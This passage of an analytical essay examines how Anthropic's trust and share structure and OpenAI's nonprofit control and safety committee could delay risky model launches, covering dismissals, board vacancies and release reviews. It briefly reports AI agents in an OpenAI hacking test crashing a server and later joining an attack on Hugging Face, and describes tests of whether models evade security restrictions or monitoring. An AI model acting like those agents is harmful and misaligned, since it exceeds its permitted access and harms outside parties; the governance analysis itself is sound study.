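Anthropic also offered the participants up to $100 million of free use, a little over half a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The larger cost was the sales it gave up, which nobody outside the company can estimate well. They can't have been crippling, since revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. Anthropic has also restricted the release of later Mythos models, but it sells the public a separate line, Claude Fable, which presumably recovers much of the lost business.

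Some commentators suspected other motives. The preview cost five times as much to use as Anthropic's best public model, so the company may have lacked the computing power to serve it to everyone. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. Either motive could have played a part, and the restriction would still have been just as useful to the organizations that needed time to repair their software.

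### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026, eight days after it resumed training, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

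Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages. A company must be able to protect secrets, particularly about models that are good at hacking, and sharing information with an evaluator can break a legitimate rule even when the motive is good. OpenAI had not shut evaluators out, since METR published its findings about the company's systems two weeks later. But employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may not work out exactly which rule the three broke.

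No public evidence connects the dismissals with a launch date or an investor. They matter here because much of the record depends on staff who talk. Without those staff, the public would not know about the refused requests for chips or the one-week test of GPT-4o. If employees become more careful about talking, OpenAI's record will look better whether or not its conduct improves.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

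A deadline is only one possible reason for a broken promise. The science of testing is weak, so a manager who overrules a worried team may believe the team hasn't shown a problem. OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 when it had testers' impressions but no test for flattery, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after two bad test scores. Commercial pressure may have been just as strong both times, and the scores may explain the different decisions. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, so safety staff may often have to argue their case without such scores.

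Companies also change their minds about which risks matter. Altman told the New Yorker, according to Tech Brew, that he was out of step with much traditional thinking about AI safety. If he had come to think that Superalignment's research was not very useful, he might have refused the team chips even if OpenAI had plenty to spare. OpenAI's original framework ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The April 2025 revision relaxed that rule and removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. Some safety experts welcomed the revision and others criticized it.

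A company's change of mind about a safety promise can be both sincere and convenient. One clue to its sincerity is whether the company announces the change. OpenAI published its new framework, so critics could attack it immediately. But it never announced that its Superalignment team would get less computing power than promised, which suggests it knew the public would see this as a broken promise.

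Publicly known cases are also an unreliable sample. Suppose safety staff object to 20 launches, and the company delays 15 of them and goes ahead with five. Anyone can examine a product that was launched in a hurry, and staff may complain to a reporter, so perhaps four of the five become known. A delay is harder to notice because outsiders seldom knew the original date. If three of the 15 delays become known, the public record contains four hurried launches and three delays. The company then seems to have gone ahead with 57% of the disputed launches, when the true figure is 25%.

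Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Outsiders know about this delay only because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic did not offer Claude to the public until March 2023, when OpenAI already had far more users.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Companies like to publicize their restraint, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, while a rushed test that happened to miss nothing important may never become public. Nobody knows which kind of case goes unreported more often.

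## Anthropic's trust and share structure

Anthropic relies on its legal form and its share structure to keep stockholders from controlling decisions about whether to hold back a model.

### What Delaware law allows

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated public purpose.

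The law doesn't say how much weight directors must give to stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, or the public benefit named in its charter. Directors meet their duty if they are well informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Suppose a six-week delay would permanently cost stockholders $1 billion and spare outsiders an expected $3 billion of harm. Directors of an ordinary company would struggle to defend the delay. Anthropic's directors could approve it, but they could also decide that customers need the model now and launch on time. A court would probably accept either choice.

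The permission can still matter a great deal. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) includes law professor Stavros Gadinis's example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argues that the offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

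Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. Directors don't owe this duty to the people the company affects, so someone harmed by a Claude model would have to bring an ordinary claim for damages. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so listing made the threshold 10,000 times lower. But an investor who now meets the threshold may just as easily complain that the directors were too careful. Directors would seldom have to pay damages, because Delaware doesn't by default treat a failure to balance the interests as disloyalty or bad faith.

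The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the directors can choose how to measure that benefit. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five aims, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. A company with such broad aims can do a lot of good without ever postponing a launch. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

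A company can also give up its public benefit corporation status. By default, Delaware law requires only the board's approval and a majority of the stockholders' votes, though a company's charter can require more. The protection this status offers therefore depends heavily on who has the votes.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's prospectus divides the stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
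|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
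| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General votes include electing the other three directors. If the founders vote together, they win even when every public investor opposes them, and issuing more Class A stock doesn't dilute their 50.1%.

The founders need very little stock to keep this control. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and could give away 98% without losing their say over the Class F share. Needing so little stock makes it easier for them to ignore investors. But it also lets them sell stock without losing control, and in Stein's model a manager who plans to sell cares more about the current share price.

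If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast the Class F votes, those votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A disagreement among the founders could therefore give ordinary investors the deciding votes on the issue that divides them. Dario Amodei would have some extra influence in such a vote because, according to Rijo, he also votes the shares of two charities.

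The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Impatient investors would therefore still find it hard to replace directors quickly, and the trust would still elect most of the board.

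The trust has a majority, with four of the seven seats, but Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of those four has additional approval requirements. If someone outside the trust can block a candidate for that seat, the trust can be sure of filling only three seats by itself, one short of a majority.

Vacancies weaken the trust further. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three elected by other stockholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. So for several months, the trust's directors could not have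 outvoted the others on a disputed launch.

### Who controls the trust

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in October. According to Anthropic, trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with the company. The founders helped pick the first trustees. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees are independent of its managers and investors.

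Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. Their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, Switzerland, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, goes further and describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

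Stockholders can also take the trust's power away. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. The lawyers described the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

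In June 2026, before Anthropic published its filing, it seemed that investors could use the override against a trust that cost them too much. Mowshowitz, however, reads the October prospectus as saying that the founders and employees together form a majority that can overrule the trust. If so, public investors are no longer the main threat to it. The founders and employees know far more about the models than investors do, so they are better placed to judge a dispute over safety. But they also have a lot to lose from a long delay, since the employees' combined holdings are worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each.

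Outsiders will find it hard to make the trustees do their job. Sharma writes that outside stockholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year, and they must keep that stake until the case ends. The 10% is calculated without the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. If about two-thirds of Anthropic's stock carries votes, 10% of those shares would be worth about $67 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. Investors who bought in the November offering can't qualify before November 2027.

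The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the agreement without meeting the 10% threshold. So if the trustees became too passive, the people best able to act would be the founders and managers whom the trustees are supposed to check. The threshold applies only to the trust agreement, so an investor with $2 million of stock could still sue over the balance of interests.

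### A disputed launch

Suppose Anthropic developed the model in the opening example, which is due in November and would bring in $1 billion in revenue that quarter. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. This time, it finds that the model can break into hospital systems, and safety staff ask for six more weeks to build safeguards.

According to the prospectus, Anthropic decides case by case whether to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee these decisions. In October its members were Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, said he had not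 seen an explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead. Together they can delay a launch. If both consider the model safe enough, they can normally approve the report without a vote of the board or the trust.

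The policy has a stricter rule for launches justified by comparison with a rival's model. Suppose the chief executive admits that the model could help hackers but argues that a rival's model already gives them similar help. If the case for launching relies heavily on that comparison, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. A refusal by either body should stop the launch, so the trustees have a direct veto in this case.

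This rule is sensible because competition makes comparisons with rivals tempting, but it also gives managers a reason to avoid them. Managers need only the two officers' approval for a report that the model is safe, but they need the board and the trust too if they acknowledge the danger and point to rivals. An overconfident report can therefore be easier to get approved than a candid one. The managers who want to launch may also be the first to judge whether a case relies "heavily" on the comparison.

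Suppose the chief executive and the officer approve the launch, but the trust's four directors object. If all seven board seats were filled, the four could order a delay and, as a last resort, dismiss the chief executive. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote could tie at three to three, and under the charter in force in early October the chief executive would have decided the matter.

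If the trust's directors supported the launch but the trustees did not, the trustees could replace those directors. But finding suitable replacements takes time, and a launch can be days away. Kreps' seat had been vacant for more than four months by early October. The trustees would also need to know about the dispute. The October charter gave them advance notice of certain events, but the examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, not an ordinary launch.

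Even a successful intervention might not last. The founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust, and Anthropic could change the policy that requires the trust's approval, just as it dropped its pause commitment in February. Either step would be slow and very public, so the founders might prefer to accept a six-week delay. They would have a much stronger reason to take one of these steps if the pause lasted a year or more and Anthropic still had large computing bills to pay.

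### Too little power or too much

Defenders of the structure can point out that it removes the simplest way for stockholders to punish caution. An ordinary board would have more reason to worry about being voted out if the share price fell. KSL reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology and have warned about its dangers for years.

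The usual criticism of bodies like the trust is that they will give in to pressure for growth. A company can reward managers for profit, but nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward trustees for it in the same way. Investors, business partners, founders and employees all have reasons to want growth, and the company needs their money or work.

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that such guardians can also do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they wouldn't renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost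 billions of dollars in market value. The following year Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter think the stockholders' power to dismiss Anthropic's trustees reduces this danger, but makes it more likely that the trustees will do too little. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that the guardians can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". He said this in June, when it was reasonable to assume that investors held the override. If the founders and employees hold it instead, the trustees have less to fear from outside investors and more from the people whose decisions they review.

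Ben & Jerry's is only a rough guide to what would happen at Anthropic. Its directors wanted to end sales in one market permanently, while Anthropic's trustees might ask for a few weeks of tests, which the company could easily survive. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Still, he is right that guardians who confront a company without enough support from the people who run it can lose both the argument and their influence. This probably gives Anthropic's trustees a reason to save their power for the most serious cases.

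Fried and Reiter also raise a problem that even perfect trustees couldn't solve. If only one or two developers have guardians, rivals without them can take the business that a careful company turns down.

### The trustees' expertise and independence

Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October were Bernanke; Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. None of the four became known for AI safety research. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did, but he left in 2024 for a government post.

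Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The criticism matters most when trustees have to approve a risk report, because they must decide whether the tests support its conclusion. It matters less when they choose directors. The trustees can hire technical advisers, and Stubbs advises the US government on defense and technology. Bernanke has experience that a safety researcher would probably lack, since central bankers sometimes have to make decisions that investors hate.

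The trustees' independence is harder to judge. They own no stock in Anthropic, so they lose nothing if its share price falls. But in August 2026 the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no public sign that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee. Even so, a trustee who hopes to join the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and a ban on owning stock does not remove that reason.

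Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission, but could also raise doubts about how independent the trustees are. The founders also have influence over the board through its nominating committee. Because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

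Anthropic's trust and share structure was harder to assess while the trust agreement was secret. In early October, loops criticized Anthropic for still not having published the agreement more than three years after setting up the trust. Anthropic filed it with its prospectus later that month.

### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November, the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

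The charge about self-improving AI has some support in Anthropic's prospectus, which makes that goal central to the business. Anthropic had already given its main answer to such criticism in February, when it argued against pausing unilaterally. The argument is serious, but it also justifies almost any speed as long as someone else is willing to go faster.

The statement is weaker evidence about the trust and the shares. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. They objected to choices by Anthropic's leaders, most of them made before the company had any public stockholders. Protecting the founders from investors doesn't resolve that objection, because the founders can use the protection to race as well as to wait.

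Three weeks before the statement, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has a unique governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture, but that this culture is still inadequate.

As far as is publicly known, the trust has never forced Anthropic's managers to delay a model, either before the listing or in the 16 days since. Fried told Gioino that another company might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

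## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its safety committee

OpenAI has a much longer record of outside control than Anthropic. A nonprofit has controlled it since its founding in 2015, and in November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, who returned within a week.

### The nonprofit and the profit cap

OpenAI's founders, among them Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, set it up as a charity to keep investors out. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and without stockholders it owed nobody a profit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

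As a nonprofit, OpenAI avoided pressure from investors but couldn't raise money from them. It had hoped for $1 billion in donations and received about $130 million. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, and capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, nearly eight times the total donations. Altman later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

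The cap on investors' returns did little to discourage haste. An investor who had put in $10 million could earn up to $1 billion, and below that limit gained as much from an early launch as an investor in any other company. The cap would limit investors' wealth and power only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, though the prospect of reaching it gave them slightly less reason to gamble on an enormous win.

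The nonprofit's directors were the main protection against ordinary commercial pressure. Only a minority could own a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The board could also dismiss the chief executive.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

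Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. They included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Investors pressed OpenAI to reinstate Altman, and some considered suing, although the company had warned them in writing that they might never see a return on their money. Stokel-Walker notes that Altman was back four days after the dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

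The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay. OpenAI's value depended on its researchers, and Microsoft could immediately give nearly all of them salaries and computing power. If the board had refused to reinstate him, it might have kept control of a company with almost no staff and no willing investors.

The failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board delayed a launch, because few employees would resign over six more weeks of tests. The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They did not prepare the staff or Microsoft for it, and they would not explain it afterwards. A board that had prepared them and explained its decision might have won. Still, a chief executive who has survived a dismissal has less reason to fear the next board's objections.

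The new board hired a law firm to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The full review remains private.

OpenAI's board has to trust managers in order to oversee safety, because its part-time directors learn about safety tests mainly from the managers they supervise. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. At a trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, testified that a board cannot accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported.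 His testimony assumed that the allegation was true, and it was not his role to decide whether it was.

### What the foundation gained and lost

Under pressure from investors' deadlines, OpenAI restructured, but after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit that controls it was renamed the OpenAI Foundation.

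The foundation received a 26% stake, worth $130 billion according to KPBS (2025), and the profit cap disappeared. Whether this was a good exchange for the foundation depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion:

| Total to divide | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
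| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation therefore does better than before if OpenAI is very successful, but much worse in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the cap. The example slightly overstates the foundation's return under the new arrangement, because its 26% stake shrinks whenever OpenAI issues new stock. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two AI safety groups, valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September but still considered the restructuring a major loss for the public.

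The change has the opposite effect on investors. They can now keep their share of any gain, however large. This increases the prize, which in the two-company example makes rushing more attractive.

### The terms on control and safety

The foundation controls the company through its Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and also lets it remove them. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) describes only the appointment power as exclusive, so it doesn't rule out someone else removing a director, though the foundation would choose the replacement. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or to create most kinds of new stock with a vote on directors. These rights last as long as the foundation keeps its Class N stock, and the foundation's board decides whether to give that up.

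On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. The California Attorney General's memorandum rules out "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than ordinary benefit corporation law. In the earlier example of a six-week delay, Anthropic's directors could weigh stockholders' $1 billion loss against the harm to outsiders. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that loss, even if the delay avoided only $100 million in harm.

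The directors could still find reasons to launch. They might argue that humanity benefits from having the model sooner, that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to pursue its mission. Each argument refers to the mission but also favors the stockholders. Directors could make these arguments sincerely, which would make a breach of the clause very hard to prove.

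Directors could also treat a disputed launch as a business matter to which the clause doesn't apply. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security". Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots' effects on people's mental health were a safety matter. On that reading, the clause covers a decision like the one to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o, and directors could not count the extra daily users in favor of launching.

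### From the advisory group to the committee

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month it disbanded its Superalignment team. At first, Altman sat on the committee and it could only make recommendations to the board (Carrier Management, 2024). Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the same article, thought it would "help streamline product development while maintaining accountability", which is concerning because the committee was meant to slow development down.

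In September 2024, OpenAI turned its safety committee into an independent committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and without Altman. According to OpenAI, the committee reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model. In a February 2025 update for a summit in Paris, the company said the committee could delay a release until any safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

The attorneys general made it harder to remove the safety committee's power unnoticed. Under the California memorandum, the committee belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own risk limits. The foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

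A decision to release a major model goes through four steps under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the later agreements:

1. Staff test the model and write one report on its dangerous capabilities and another on the safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model.
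3. Altman, or someone designated to act instead, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can demand more safeguards or stop the release.

If the advisory group recommends six more weeks of tests and Altman disagrees, the launch can go ahead unless the committee steps in. It is unclear whether the committee must approve every major release or can only object. A slow or poorly informed committee would delay a launch if its approval were required, but would let the launch through if it could only object. The memorandum promised the committee an "effective approval right" by contract, which suggests that approval is required, the safer arrangement, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

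In November 2026 OpenAI added reviews at earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. When a model moves from research to staff use, it leaves its isolated environment and gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore first tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. The advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the committee oversees them.

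The earlier review should be easier to protect from commercial pressure. When a model is about to move from research to staff use, the company has usually promised customers nothing, and a few weeks' delay costs no immediate revenue. By the last review, the company may have a launch date, a sales plan and a rival's announcement to answer. But the advisory group "may" examine a decision, and that wording doesn't specify who decides whether it does.

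In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's new law and the European Union's code of practice. The company says it will also keep using the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain considers the new framework narrower and weaker. For example, it omits the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. California can penalize OpenAI for failing to follow the new framework, but the state may have no direct way to penalize the company for skipping a step that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

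### Whether the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its requests for more data had also delayed models on many other occasions. Kolter also said the company had not pushed back.

The chair's testimony is better evidence than a company's description of its own rules because it was given under oath, but it lacks detail. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the delays hurt the company. Managers had no reason to resist a delay if they already expected to miss the launch date. The testimony also came before the pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in August and September 2026. Saachi Jain, who explained why OpenAI had shelved Astra, is an OpenAI executive, and managers may well have made that decision before the committee needed to.

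The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test, and it is unclear how involved the committee was. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking abilities on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed such tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee oversaw the investigation afterwards, but has not said whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. The power to halt releases would have been little help because the damage happened during testing, but the committee's authority also covers development, so it could have acted if it had known.

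The committee's greatest difficulty is probably learning enough about the company to oversee it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation has staff to help them with oversight, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The California memorandum obliges the company to supply the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, but only if the foundation requests them. The foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. On paper, this corrects one weakness of the 2023 board.

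The committee depends on OpenAI's staff until it has its own. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which produces much of the evidence in the first step. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed an open letter to the committee and the advisory group, among others. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* asked them to make clear how employees may work with outside experts, "so that no one has to guess". Before the dismissal, Mikita Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor AI systems with board members. If employees now hesitate to talk to board members, the committee will learn less, whatever its legal powers.

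### Directors on both boards

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it controls. The foundation's strongest power is to remove the company's directors, but removing the whole board would mean most of the foundation's directors removing themselves from it. The foundation could still remove one or two directors, such as the chief executive.

Overlapping boards can help because directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is planning, while a separate board might hear only what managers chose to pass on. Both boards must also follow the same mission on safety questions. But the same directors spend the rest of the meeting on revenue, fundraising and the planned listing. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined both boards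 in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. That gives them business reasons to want better models soon, but also to want reliable ones.

The attorneys general required the chair of the safety committee to stay off the company's board. The chair, Kolter, attends board meetings as an observer and receives all the information directors regularly get. This is a sensible compromise because it keeps the chair informed without creating a duty to stockholders.

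In September 2026, Paul Christiano became the second director to sit only on the foundation's board. He also joined the safety committee and is a nonvoting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, so he can judge a technical report himself, which few directors can do. He also advises the US government's center for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, apparently in his government role.

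Delaware required two directors to sit only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Christiano's appointment, about a month before that deadline, brought the number to two, with Kolter as the other. In California's version, OpenAI promised that at least one "current" director besides Kolter would sit only on that board. If "current" meant already on the board in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify, though he is probably a better choice for the purpose than a director who merely gave up a second seat.

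Kolter and Christiano are still a minority on the foundation's board. They can inform and argue with the other directors, and make it embarrassing to ignore a warning. To stop a launch over the company's objections, they would need support from foundation directors who also sit on the company's board.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had donated to the nonprofit in its early years, sued to reverse all this. He asked for tens of billions of dollars in damages, an end to the for-profit conversion, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI called the suit an attempt by Musk, who also owned xAI, to weaken a competitor. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) covered the trial day by day.

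The verdict left the 2025 restructuring in place but did not decide whether nonprofit control makes OpenAI safer. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The testimony of Kolter and Taylor was the most useful part of the trial for assessing how nonprofit control affects safety.

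Unless Musk wins an appeal, enforcement will depend mostly on the attorneys general, who have more means of oversight than an ordinary regulator. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and the office can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review major transactions. If the foundation agrees to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors, it must tell the attorney general at least 21 days beforehand. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's stock and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

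## Making delay affordable and broken promises costly

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee may be able to order a delay, but a delay would still lose the company sales. Some measures make that loss easier for managers to accept, and others make it more expensive to break a safety promise.

### What a delay would have cost Anthropic in one quarter

Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show that a delay can ruin a quarter's profit while hardly affecting the company's ability to pay its bills. Revenue was $16.956 billion and adjusted operating profit was $2.463 billion, a margin of about 15%, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). These final figures were better than the early ones Mowshowitz had cited, which were $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and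 available credit, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

Suppose one new model brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. Releasing it half a quarter late would have cost Anthropic 10% of the quarter's revenue, and a 90-day delay would have cost about 20%.

| | Revenue | Adjusted operating profit | Lost profit as a share of available funds |
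|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $16.96 billion | $2.46 billion | |
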